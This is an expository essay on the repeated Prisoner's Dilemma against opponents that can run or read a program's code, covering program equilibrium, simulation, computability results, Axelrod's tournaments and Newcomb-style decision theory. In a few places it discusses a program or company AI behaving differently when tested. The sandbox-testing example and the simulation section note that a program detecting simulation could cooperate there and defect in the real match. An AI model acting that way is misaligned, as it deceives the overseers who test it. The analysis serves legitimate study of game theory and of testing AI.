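# Choosing a move in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma when the opponent can run or read your code

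## The repeated game and the ways a program can be seen

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without knowing the other's choice. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the name and the prison story come from Albert Tucker. In the story, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each a better deal for confessing. Each suspect gains by confessing, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both confess than if both stay silent.

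In the repeated game, the same two players meet many times, so a player can answer a defection in one round with a defection in the next. In the classical theory, players can base their choices only on the moves already made. But when a player is a computer program, an opponent who can run it or read its code before moving can also respond to moves the program has not made yet, which may change the best way to play.

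### A single round

*New Winning Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mathieu and Delahaye, 2017) gives the payoffs below as the classical values. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row plays D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four numbers have standard letters. T = 5 is the temptation to defect on a cooperator, R = 3 is the reward for mutual cooperation, P = 1 is the punishment for mutual defection, and S = 0 is the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector.

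If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Defection earns more in both cases, so D strictly dominates C, and since the table is symmetric, the same holds for Column. Two players who reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. To reason this way, each player needs to know only their own payoffs, not how the other thinks.

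A *best reply* to an opponent is the strategy that earns the most against that opponent. In a single round, D is the best reply to both C and D. Two strategies that are best replies to each other form a Nash equilibrium, and mutual defection is the only one in this table.

The repeated game also requires 2R > T + S. Here 6 > 5, so two players who take turns exploiting each other average 2.5 points a round each, less than the 3 they would get by always cooperating.

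### A known last round, or a constant chance of another

Suppose both players know the match will last exactly ten rounds. Each would earn 30 points if both always cooperated and 10 if both always defected. The argument for defecting anyway starts from the last round and is called *backward induction*. In round 10, there is no later round in which to reward or punish a move, so both players defect, as they would in a single-round game. In round 9, they know that both will defect in round 10 whatever they do now, so only the round 9 payoffs are at stake and both defect again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1.

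Strictly, this shows that mutual defection is the only *subgame-perfect* equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies that remain best replies to each other from every point the match could reach, including points it never reaches. The players don't need to know the exact length, because a commonly known upper bound is enough to start the induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this observation to Gregory Kavka. On this argument, a shopkeeper and a customer who can work out that they will never make more than 10¹² transactions would cheat each other from the first one.

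Few people play like that. In long matches of fixed length they tend to behave much as they do when the length is uncertain, except in the last few rounds. The usual explanation is that the argument assumes too much. Each player must be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of it, and so on, and must stay certain after seeing evidence against it. After eight rounds of mutual cooperation, a player is still supposed to expect a defection from someone who has never defected. The encyclopedia's newer text describes several ways to relax these assumptions. In one, from David Kreps and colleagues in 1982, a player thinks there is some chance that the other follows a simple reciprocating rule, and there are then equilibria in which both defect only near the end. Another treats the players as machines of limited size. A machine too small to count the rounds cannot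 cooperate until just before the end and then defect, so it can be an equilibrium for both players to use the same strategy that cooperates often. Both results also allow equilibria with very little cooperation, so they show only that cooperation is possible in a finite match.

The second form of the repeated game has no known end. After each round there is a constant probability δ that another follows. δ is also called the *discount factor*, because it can be read as the weight a player gives to the next round's points relative to this round's. The arithmetic is the same either way. With δ = 0.9, the match lasts 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 rounds on average, and permanent mutual cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 points, counted from any round. Backward induction cannot start, because no round is certain to be the last and the future looks the same from every round. As δ falls towards 0, the game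 approaches the single-round game, and defection is again the better move.

### Strategies as functions of past moves

A strategy for the repeated game must specify a move for every situation that could arise. If players can observe only past moves, a strategy is a function that takes the history of the match so far and returns C or D. Two such functions recur throughout the literature.

- *Tit-for-tat* returns C on the empty history, and afterwards returns the opponent's previous move.
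- *Grim trigger* returns C as long as the history contains no defection by the opponent, and returns D for the rest of the match once it does. Mathieu and Delahaye list it as "spiteful".

An opponent who defects once, in round 2, brings out the difference:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total for the strategy | Total for the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's move | C | D | C | C | C | | |
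| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | C | 14 | 14 |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D | 18 | 8 |

Grim trigger scores well here only because this opponent keeps cooperating while it gets zero points a round. If the opponent defected in return, both players would get 1 point a round from then on.

No strategy based only on past moves is a best reply to every opponent. Mathieu and Delahaye give a short proof that needs only the first round. To do as well as possible, a player must open with D against a program that always defects, but with C against grim trigger in a long match. The history is empty at that point, so the player cannot tell the two opponents apart.

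An observer may also be unable to distinguish two strategies from their past moves, however many rounds are played. For example, "always defect" and "defect, unless the opponent cooperated in round 15" produce the same moves against an opponent who never cooperates. Someone watching that match would not learn that the second strategy contains an instruction about round 15.

### Three kinds of access

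A program is a strategy written down. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) builds on John von Neumann's point that the same string of symbols can be both instructions that a computer carries out and a file that another program can read and compare. An opponent may be able to run and read your program, only run it, or do neither.

When players have access to **past moves only**, it makes no difference whether they are programs. The entrants in Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the early 1980s were programs, but they could base their choices only on the record of play.

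An opponent who can **run the program** can feed it any input and observe the output, which is called *simulation*. Simulation reveals parts of a strategy that the actual match leaves unused. For example, one run on a history with a cooperation in round 15 exposes the odd instruction above. Simulation also solves the first-round problem, since a player can run the opponent on a history that begins with a defection to find out whether it is playing grim trigger. But each run shows the response to only one input. A deterministic program that reacts to its opponent's moves over ten rounds can face 1,023 different histories, few enough to try them all. Over a hundred rounds there are more than 10³⁰. If the program also uses random numbers, a run shows the result of one draw, which may differ from the draw in the real match.

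Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study a strong form of this access, in which one player can pay to learn the other's actual move before choosing. The simulated player either cannot tell that it is being simulated or cannot react to it. In their example, Alice considers trusting a company's AI with savings of $100,000. If the AI cooperates, the two sides split a profit of $50,000, and if it defects, the company takes everything. Without simulation, Alice walks away. When she can pay $7,000 to test the AI in a sandbox, there is an equilibrium in which she tests it five times in six and trusts it without testing otherwise, while the company defects 7% of the time. Both sides gain on average. The defection rate cannot be zero in equilibrium, because Alice would then have no reason to pay for the test, and without the test the company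 would have every reason to defect.

An opponent that can **read the code** can do all this too, if it has a computer to run the code on. It can also compare the text with its own, or look for a proof that the program will cooperate in every one of those 10³⁰ histories. Tit-for-tat takes only two lines, so reading it is far quicker than running it. The reverse may be true of a large neural network, because proving anything about such a program's output can be difficult or impossible, whereas running it is easy, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

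A program can also be partly visible to its opponent. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) represents different levels of visibility with a function that takes the opponent's actual program and returns the belief about it that a player's own program receives. The code is fully open if the function always returns certainty about the exact program, and the game is the ordinary one if the function returns the same belief for every program. Querying a deployed AI model whose weights are hidden falls somewhere between these two cases.

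### Two programs that simulate each other

Simulation runs into trouble when both sides use it. Let each program run the other and copy the result:

```
def A(opponent): return opponent(A)
def B(opponent): return opponent(B)
```

To find A's move against B, the computer has to evaluate B(A), which calls A(B), which calls B(A) again, so neither program ever returns a move. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection would each fit the two definitions, but the computation reaches neither. If one program copies its opponent and the other does the opposite, no pair of moves is consistent. The endless loop doesn't occur if only one side simulates. When A simulates tit-for-tat, for example, tit-for-tat looks up A's last move and stops.

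Designers can keep two programs from simulating each other forever by setting a time limit on the simulation, running the opponent on a different input from the one in the actual match, stopping at random, or replacing the simulation with a proof.

The rules also have to cover programs that never halt. Tennenholtz uses a programming language without loops, so every program halts. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, allows either a guarantee that programs halt or a default outcome, for instance D, for those that do not. Cooper and colleagues leave the payoffs undefined when a program doesn't halt, and add restrictions so that no program can gain by failing to halt on purpose. These rules matter because a program that could freeze the match at will could use that as a threat, which the payoff table doesn't include.

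### Choosing a program and choosing a move

In a *program game*, each player submits a program that receives the other player's program as input and then plays. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) calls this an "open-source game". If the players submit p₁ and p₂ for a single round, the moves are p₁(p₂) and p₂(p₁), and the payoffs come from the table. In the repeated game, each program also receives the history and returns one move per round. Programs usually have access to their own code as well, which A and B above need to pass themselves on. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the basic idea to J. V. Howard in 1988, though Oesterheld finds it in a 1984 paper by Preston McAfee.

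A *program equilibrium* is a set of submitted programs such that no player gains by submitting a different one. Two copies of "always defect" qualify, since no program can earn more than 1 point a round against one that always defects. Tennenholtz proved that other program equilibria can support a wide range of payoffs, including the payoff from mutual cooperation in a single round.

The players in a program game are the people who write the programs, and they face a different decision from the programs themselves. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) separates the two decisions into a higher-level game, in which designers choose agents, and a base game, in which the agents choose moves. For any opponent, we can therefore ask both which program a designer should submit and what a program that is already running should output.

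The best move can depend on whether the designer or the running program is choosing. Suppose the opponent in a single round is program B, which runs the program it faces and plays the same move. A designer who submits "always cooperate" gets 3 points, and one who submits "always defect" gets 1. The designer's choice changes B's move because the submitted program is B's input. For a program choosing its move mid-match, after B has finished its simulation, B's move is already fixed. If that move is C, defecting scores 5 and cooperating scores 3, and the dominance argument still applies. But B has already run this same program, so if the program defects because of that argument, it also defected in B's simulation, and B plays D.

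A closely related problem in philosophy is the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact replica of oneself. Some hold that one should cooperate, because the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Others hold that one should defect, because one's choice has no causal influence on the replica's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports committed defenders of both positions. The designer can avoid the dispute by making a *commitment*, a rule of play that is fixed before the game and that its owner cannot change during play.

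A commitment that the opponent can inspect also changes the starting point of backward induction. In the ten-round match, the argument began by deducing that both players would defect in round 10. If each program can read the other's code, it can read the instruction for round 10 instead of deducing it, and that instruction may be "cooperate". A designer who writes "defect" there has to consider what an opponent who reads it will do in rounds 1 to 9.

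## Playing against a program that reacts only to past moves

When a player has the opponent's complete source code but the opponent sees only the player's moves, the player's code affects the opponent only through those moves. A designer choosing a program and a program choosing a move therefore face the same problem of finding the moves that earn the most. A short calculation finds them against tit-for-tat, but against some other opponents no computer program can produce the best moves, even though they exist.

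### Tit-for-tat over 100 rounds

Cooperating in all 100 rounds against tit-for-tat earns the player 300 points. Cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in round 100 earns 99 × 3 + 5 = 302, because tit-for-tat has no later round in which to respond. Tit-for-tat then gets 99 × 3 + 0 = 297.

No other sequence does as well. If the player also defects in round 50 and cooperates in round 51 to restore cooperation, those two rounds earn 5 + 0 = 5 points instead of 6, for a total of 301. If the player instead defects in both of the last two rounds, those rounds earn 5 + 1 = 6 points instead of 3 + 5 = 8, for a total of 300.

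The best reply to this reply depends on the whole program, not only on the 100 moves it makes against tit-for-tat. If the program cooperates 99 times whatever happens, a player who always defects gets 496 points. But a program that plays tit-for-tat for 99 rounds and then defects makes the same moves against tit-for-tat, and it also punishes early defections. The best reply to that program is to cooperate for 98 rounds and defect in the last two. This earns 98 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 300 points, compared with 298 for waiting until round 100. Repeating the step gives the following sequence:

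| Opponent | Best reply defects from | Player's total | Opponent's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat throughout | Round 100 | 302 | 297 |
| Tit-for-tat for 99 rounds, then D | Round 99 | 300 | 295 |
| Tit-for-tat for 98 rounds, then D | Round 98 | 298 | 293 |
| … | … | … | … |
| Tit-for-tat for 1 round, then D | Round 1 | 104 | 99 |
| Always D | Round 1 | 100 | 100 |

After a hundred steps, both programs always defect, as in backward induction. But a player who knows that the opponent is plain tit-for-tat has no reason to go past the first row. Tit-for-tat will cooperate in round 100 if the player cooperated in round 99, whatever anyone has deduced about rational players. So both cooperate for 99 rounds, and the player defects only in round 100.

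### Tit-for-tat with no known last round

With a constant probability δ of another round, the player can no longer save a defection for the end. Since tit-for-tat's next move depends only on the player's last move, the player faces the same choice whenever that last move was the same, and some best reply makes the same choice each time. That leaves three ways to play:

- Always cooperating earns 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).
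- Always defecting earns 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).
- Alternating, starting with a defection, earns 5 + 0 + 5δ² + 0 + … = 5/(1 − δ²).

Cooperating does at least as well as always defecting if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. In payoff letters, this threshold is (T − R)/(T − P).

Cooperating does at least as well as alternating if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5/(1 − δ²). Since 1 − δ² = (1 − δ)(1 + δ), this simplifies to 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, so δ must be at least 2/3. The general threshold is (T − R)/(R − S). A player who alternates gains T − R = 2 points in one round and loses R − S = 3 points in the next, so alternating has no advantage if the next round counts at least two-thirds as much as the current one. The usual requirement that 2R > T + S keeps this threshold below 1.

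| δ | Always cooperate | Alternate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.21 | **5.25** |
| 0.6 | 7.50 | **7.81** | 6.50 |
| 0.9 | **30.00** | 26.32 | 14.00 |

Against tit-for-tat, always defecting is best when δ, the probability of another round, is below 1/4, alternating is best between 1/4 and 2/3, and cooperating is best above 2/3. Steady cooperation has to do better than both always defecting and alternating, and with these payoffs, beating alternation requires a higher δ. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* recommends always cooperating with tit-for-tat, which is right only if another round is likely enough.

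### Opponents with finitely many states

The same method works for any opponent with a finite number of internal states. Such an opponent is a *finite automaton*. It has a list of states, a move for each state, and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the player's latest move. Tit-for-tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Rubinstein's *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1986) restricts both players to finite automata.

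A player who has the machine's description can always work out its current state from the moves so far. The rest of the history doesn't matter, because the state determines how the machine will respond to anything the player does next. This makes the match a *decision process*, in which each move by the player earns a payoff and leads to a new state. Let V(s) be the most that the player can earn from state s onwards. Then:

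V(s) = the larger, over the player's two moves, of (this round's payoff + δ × V(next state))

There is one such equation for each state. A computer can solve them by starting from any guess and applying the equations repeatedly, since each pass multiplies the largest error by at most δ. The solution gives a best move for each of the opponent's states, so the best reply is also a finite automaton, with no more states than the opponent.

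Grim trigger has two states, a cooperating one and a punishing one that it never leaves. Take δ = 0.9:

1. In the punishing state, the player gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, and neither move changes the state. So the player should defect, and V(punishing) = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.
2. In the cooperating state, defecting earns 5 now and leads to the punishing state, which gives 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14.
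3. Cooperating earns 3 and leaves the machine in the same state. Doing this forever is worth 30, which is more than 14, so the player should cooperate.

For other values of δ, the choice is between cooperating forever and defecting forever, so the threshold is again 1/2. Alternating no longer has an advantage, because grim trigger never cooperates again after a defection. So if δ is between 1/2 and 2/3, a player should always cooperate with grim trigger but defect against tit-for-tat every other round.

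If the match has a known length, the player also has to keep track of the round number. The calculation works backwards from the last round, and against a two-state machine over 100 rounds it takes 200 small comparisons. The best reply to grim trigger is then again to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, for 302 points. This reply requires a machine with 100 states to count the rounds. A 50-state machine that repeats 49 cooperations and a defection can still profit from the last round, and gets 301 points against tit-for-tat.

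All this requires the opponent's description, and without it a player can take far longer to find a good strategy. *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, by Fortnow and Whang, gives an example of an opponent that works like a combination lock. It defects until the player has made a particular sequence of moves, and then cooperates for as long as the player defects. A player who reads the code can enter the sequence immediately and then collect 5 points a round, but one who sees only moves has to search for it. For any search method, some lock with n states keeps defecting for the first 2ⁿ⁻¹ rounds, which is more than a million rounds when n is 21.

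A best reply can also be hard to compute when a player knows only the probability of facing each of several machines. Ben-Porath (1990), in *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games*, showed that the time needed to find one can grow faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, although the problem becomes manageable if the number of possible machines is known in advance.

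### Opponents with no computable best reply

A general program can store the whole history and calculate for longer as the match goes on, so it isn't limited to a fixed number of states. The standard mathematical model of such a program is a *Turing machine*, a computer with unlimited memory. A strategy is *computable* if some Turing machine returns its move for every possible history.

Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, note that every finite automaton has a best reply that is also a finite automaton, but there may be no finite automaton that can find it. A Turing machine can always find it. Nachbar and Zame show, however, that Turing machines can't always find best replies to each other, and that in some cases no computable best reply exists.

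The theorems use two measures of payoff. One discounts later rounds by δ, as above. The other, the *limit-of-means* payoff, is the long-run average per round (strictly, the lower limit of the average, because the average may not converge). The payoffs in any finite number of rounds don't affect it.

- Knoblauch (1994), in *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved two results for the infinitely repeated game with limit-of-means payoffs. One computable strategy has no best reply at all, and another has a best reply but no computable one.
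- Nachbar and Zame proved that a large class of infinitely repeated games with discounting, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, has computable strategies with no computable best reply. A best reply of some kind always exists in a discounted game, as Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, notes, so Knoblauch's first case cannot arise there.
- Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, worked out exactly which games have the problem. They assumed two players, finitely many moves, strategies without randomness and limit-of-means payoffs. An opponent can have a computable strategy with a best reply but no computable one exactly when the player's highest payoff in the table exceeds their *minmax*, the most they can guarantee when the opponent tries to hold them down. In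 the Prisoner's Dilemma these numbers are 5 and 1.

Dargaj and Simonsen also asked when such a strategy can be part of a Nash equilibrium, so that the opponent doesn't lower its own payoff by using it. This is possible exactly when the player has at least two moves and some equilibrium of the repeated game gives them more than their minmax. Steady cooperation gives 3, so the Prisoner's Dilemma meets this condition too.

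It is easy to write a program that has no best reply. One example defects until the player first defects, in round t, and from then on defects only in rounds divisible by t + 1. A player who always defects from round t onwards averages 5 − 4/(t + 1) in the long run, which is 4.6 for t = 9 and 4.96 for t = 99. The player can always raise this average by waiting one more round before defecting, but a player who never defects averages 0.

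The program that has a best reply but no computable one relies on a problem that no computer can solve. Number all possible programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and run each one on its own number. Let A be the set of numbers whose programs halt with output 0, and B the set whose programs halt with any other output. Some programs never halt, and their numbers are in neither set. No program that always halts can print 1 for every member of A and 0 for every member of B. Suppose one did, and its number was k. If it prints 0 when run on k, then k is in A, and it should have printed 1. If it prints anything else, then k is in B, and it should have printed 0.

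Dargaj and Simonsen's proof turns this into a strategy. With grim trigger as the starting point, it works like this:

1. The opponent plays grim trigger, except that rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on are tests, which don't set off the trigger in the usual way. In round 2ᵗ, the player must cooperate if t is in A and defect if t is in B. If t is in neither set, both moves are acceptable.
2. The opponent doesn't know the right answer when it gives the test. But as the match goes on, it runs program t for more and more steps. If the program halts and the player's answer was wrong, the opponent defects forever. Each round takes only a finite amount of calculation, so the opponent's strategy is computable.
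3. A player who answers every test correctly and otherwise cooperates averages 3 points a round, because the tests become too rare to affect the average. A player who gets one wrong eventually faces permanent defection and averages at most 1.
4. A best reply must therefore answer every test correctly. A computer program that did this could also separate A from B, which is impossible.

Every computable reply therefore averages at most 1, although an average of 3 exists.

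Even an opponent with limited calculation time can hold every computable reply to a lower average payoff than a non-computable reply can get. Fortnow and Whang constructed one whose calculation time per round is at most a fixed power of the round number. It divides the match into phases, each twice as long as the one before, and in each phase it checks one guess about which program the player is running. If the guessed program, run for a set number of steps, would have made the same move as the player in a particular earlier round, the opponent defects for the whole phase. Every computable player is running some program, so the opponent defects for a whole phase again and again. With Fortnow and Whang's payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, every computable reply gets a long-run average of at most 2.5, while a non-computable reply gets 4. If the temptation payoff is 5 instead of 4, the same argument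 gives at most 3 for computable replies and 5 for a non-computable one.

These results rule out a general method for finding a best reply to any program, even for a bot that has its opponent's full code. But they assume that the match never ends. In a 100-round match against a deterministic program that always halts, the bot could in principle try all of the roughly 10³⁰ sequences of its own moves and pick the best. In practice, it would need to exploit some structure in the program, such as a small number of states.

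Discounting also limits how many points a bot can lose. With δ = 0.9, all the rounds after round 100 are together worth at most 50 × 0.9¹⁰⁰ points, or about 0.001, measured at the start of the match. A bot that planned the first 100 rounds perfectly and ignored the rest would lose no more than that. Even against the opponent with the tests, a bot with a table of correct answers to the first 40 tests would be safe until round 2⁴¹, more than two trillion rounds into the match. I would therefore treat the theorems as a limit on what a bot can guarantee against every opponent, and the size of the search as the more immediate problem.

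### Axelrod's tournaments

Without the code, a player has to choose a program that does well against many possible opponents. No method of prediction works against all of them. Nachbar points out that for any rule that predicts the next move from past moves, there is an opponent that does the opposite of what the rule predicts.

The programs in Axelrod's two tournaments could react only to past moves. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes both tournaments. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and the highest average score won. Tit-for-tat won both the first tournament, which had 14 entries, and the second, which had 63. In the second, Axelrod hid the match lengths, which he had drawn using a 0.00346 chance of stopping after each move. The chance of another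 round was therefore above 0.996, far above the 2/3 threshold.

Tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournaments without ever outscoring its opponent in a match. It defects only in response to a defection, so it can recover points it lost to its opponent but never get ahead. Its high average score came from long runs of mutual cooperation. Axelrod attributed its success to five properties: it never defects first, it retaliates, it forgives, it isn't designed to outscore its opponent, and it is simple.

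Knight and colleagues recovered the original Fortran code for the entries in Axelrod's second tournament and reran it 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs, and an entry by Otto Borufsen, which had originally come third, won 31%. Tit-for-tat's original win was therefore the most likely result, but other random draws could have produced a different winner. The field also suited tit-for-tat. Entrants knew the results of the first tournament, many had designed programs to cooperate with rules like tit-for-tat, and the programs cooperated in 75% of moves on average.

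The researchers then added newer programs from a library of 209. Tit-for-tat won in about 85% of cases when they added one and in 61% when they added three. When they put all 272 programs into one tournament, Borufsen's entry did best of the original programs, in 16th place, and tit-for-tat finished lower. Most of the leading programs were trained with evolutionary algorithms and similar methods, and they cooperated with each other while exploiting weaker opponents.

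Tit-for-tat also did worse when moves sometimes went wrong. If two copies of tit-for-tat are cooperating and one defects by accident, they take turns defecting and average 2.5 points each a round instead of 3, until another accident breaks the pattern. Borufsen's program resembles tit-for-tat but has extra rules for escaping alternating defections. When Knight and colleagues flipped 1% of moves at random among the original 63 entries, Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat.

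## Playing against an opponent that simulates the current move

Tit-for-tat responds to a defection one round late, so it has no answer to a defection in the last round. An opponent that can run the player's program does have one. Before each round, it runs the program on the history so far and plays whatever move the program returns:

```
def simulator(program, history): return program(history)
```

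This opponent works like tit-for-tat, except that it simulates the player's program and copies the player's current move instead of the previous one. We first assume that the player's program is deterministic, always halts, and cannot tell a simulated run from the real one.

### A hundred rounds of matching moves

In each round, the program and the simulator's copy of it receive the same history, so they return the same move. Every round is therefore (C, C) or (D, D). A program that cooperates in k of the 100 rounds earns 3k + (100 − k) = 100 + 2k points, which is 300 if it always cooperates and 100 if it always defects.

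| Program | Points against tit-for-tat | Points against the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Always C | 300 | 300 |
| C for 99 rounds, then D | 302 | 298 |
| Alternate, starting with D | 250 | 200 |
| Always D | 104 | 100 |

Defecting in round 100 gains two points against tit-for-tat but loses two against the simulator. Backward induction fails against the simulator at its first step, which requires the opponent's move in round 100 to stay the same whatever the player's program does in that round.

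The discount factor doesn't matter either. Steady cooperation is best against the simulator even if there is only one round, whereas against tit-for-tat it is best only if the chance of another round is at least 2/3. The program also doesn't need to punish defection. "Always cooperate" does as well against the simulator as any program can, though it gets nothing against an opponent that always defects.

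Randomising doesn't help the player. If the program cooperates with probability p and the simulated run makes its own random draw, the player averages 1 + 3p − p² points a round, which is highest at p = 1, where it equals 3. To earn more than that, the program would have to detect when it is being simulated. It could then return C in the simulation and D in the match, for a total of 500 points.

### When the simulation is sometimes wrong

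Suppose the simulation is right with probability r in each round, whichever move the program returns. A program that cooperates gets 3 points when the simulation is right and 0 when it is wrong, for an average of 3r. A program that defects gets 1 when it is right and 5 when it is wrong, for an average of r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r. Cooperating earns more when 3r > 5 − 4r, which means r > 5/7, or about 71%. For general payoffs, the threshold is (T − S)/((R − S) + (T − P)). At r = 0.9, cooperating earns 2.7 points a round and defecting earns 1.4. At r = 0.6, cooperating earns 1.8 and defecting earns 2.6.

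Tit-for-tat is a poor program to submit against this opponent. If the simulator defects by mistake, tit-for-tat defects in the next round. The simulator correctly predicts this and defects too, and both keep defecting until another mistake. With r = 0.9, tit-for-tat earns about 208 points in 100 rounds, compared with 270 for always cooperating.

If the program can use random draws that the simulation doesn't share, the threshold becomes a range from r = 2/3 to r = 4/5, where the best program cooperates only part of the time. At r = 0.75, cooperating with probability 3/4 earns 2.28 points a round, slightly more than the 2.25 from always cooperating.

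All these figures assume that the prediction would change if the program returned a different move. But by the time the program moves, the simulator has finished its run. Suppose the simulator's move is already settled, and is C with probability q. Cooperating then earns 3q points on average, and defecting earns 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. Defecting is better by 1 + q points, whatever q is.

### Newcomb's problem

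Philosophers have argued over the same two calculations since 1969, when Robert Nozick published *Newcomb's problem*. A player faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take the opaque box alone or both. A predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both boxes gives $1,000 more than taking it alone, but people who take only the opaque box tend to leave with $1,000,000.

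*Evidential decision theory* evaluates an action by what the player should expect on learning that they chose it. Taking one box is good evidence that the million is there, so the theory recommends taking one box. It recommends cooperating against the simulator when r is above 5/7. *Causal decision theory* counts only what the action causes. The player's choice cannot change the contents of the box or the result of a finished simulation, so this theory recommends taking both boxes and defecting.

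David Lewis argued in "Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem" (1979) that the two puzzles have the same structure. In both, a player can take or leave a small sure gain, while a larger gain depends on something the player cannot affect (the predictor's forecast in Newcomb's problem, the other prisoner's choice in the Dilemma). If the prisoners think alike, one prisoner's choice works as a forecast of the other's, even if nobody intended it as one. With Newcomb's sums, taking one box has the higher evidential value once the forecast's accuracy passes 50.05%. With the payoffs used here, cooperating has the higher evidential value only above 71.4%, because the gain from defecting is larger relative to the possible gain from cooperation. Lewis thought that taking both boxes and defecting were the rational choices.

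One objection to Lewis is that the other prisoner is also making a decision. Kovařík and colleagues point out that writers on Newcomb's problem usually treat the predictor as following a fixed rule, while the other player in a game has aims and can respond strategically. The simulator follows a fixed rule, so it fits Newcomb's problem better than an ordinary prisoner does.

The main objection to causal decision theory is that it does badly by its own standard. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, compare its advice with the policy a player would have wanted to commit to beforehand. In Newcomb's problem, that policy is to take one box. A causal reasoner who could choose a program before the simulator ran it would also choose one that cooperates, because the program would then cause the prediction. But if the forecast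 came from the player's DNA at birth, a later commitment would have no effect on it, and causal decision theory would still recommend taking both boxes.

Causal theorists reply that the predictor simply rewards irrational people. For any decision theory, one can construct an unfair problem, such as one in which someone punches everybody who uses that theory. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview with Filan, Oesterheld suggests that the outcome of a fair problem should depend on how an agent behaves, not on which theory it uses, though he doubts that this condition is enough. The simulator meets this condition because it responds only to the moves the program returns. A causal reasoner who returned C would get the same 3 points as anyone else.

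Evidential decision theory has trouble with actions that are symptoms of something bad but don't cause it. Suppose a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is then evidence of having the gene, so the theory seems to imply that people shouldn't smoke, even if they enjoy it. Its defenders reply that people who already know how much they want to smoke learn nothing more about their genes from smoking. Similarly, if two programs tend to cooperate together only because the same person wrote them, and neither can see the other, one program's cooperation may still count under evidential decision theory as a reason to expect the other's.

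*Functional decision theory* recommends the output that would be best for the player's calculation to return, wherever that calculation runs. The simulator runs the same calculation, so returning C means that both sides play C. The theory also recommends smoking in the example above, because the gene doesn't run a copy of the player's reasoning. Applying the theory is difficult because it requires saying what would happen if a deterministic program returned a move that it doesn't return. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this problem with Emmy, an agent who is part of the environment she reasons about. She takes only one action, so it isn't clear what it means for that action to be better than the ones she never takes. Most people would agree on which moves change together when the opponent runs the same code, but there is no agreed way to decide this if the opponent runs a simplified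 model of the code or a similar program by another author.

*Updateless decision theory* evaluates responses to an input as if the player hadn't yet learned anything from that input. In the version in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the player's program estimates how the other programs in the world would run if it returned each possible output, then returns the output with the highest expected value. Here the theory also recommends cooperating. Critics object that it can require players to accept a loss for the sake of possibilities they already know didn't come true. In the usual example, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails it asks for $100, and on heads it pays $10,000 to anyone who would have paid on tails. The theory recommends paying even after the player has seen the coin land tails.

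As before, a designer can avoid the dispute by committing to a program that cooperates, which all four theories recommend if r is high enough. Their recommendations differ only for a program that chooses its move during the match.

### The possibility of being the simulation

A causal reasoner may have a reason to cooperate even then. If the simulation is exact, the program can't determine whether it is running in the match or inside the simulator. If it is inside the simulator, its output causes the opponent's move.

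Cooper and colleagues calculate the advantage of taking one box in Newcomb's problem for a player who thinks they are equally likely to be the real player or the simulation. Taking one box gains the player $1,000,000 if they are the simulation and loses them $1,000 if they are real, so on average it is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

The margin is much smaller in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the other run cooperates. If this run is the simulation, returning C changes the opponent's move from D to C and raises the player's payoff from 0 to 3. If this run is the real one, returning C lowers the payoff from 5 to 3. With equal chances, cooperating gains 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 points on average. The program should cooperate if it assigns a probability above 2/5 to being the simulation.

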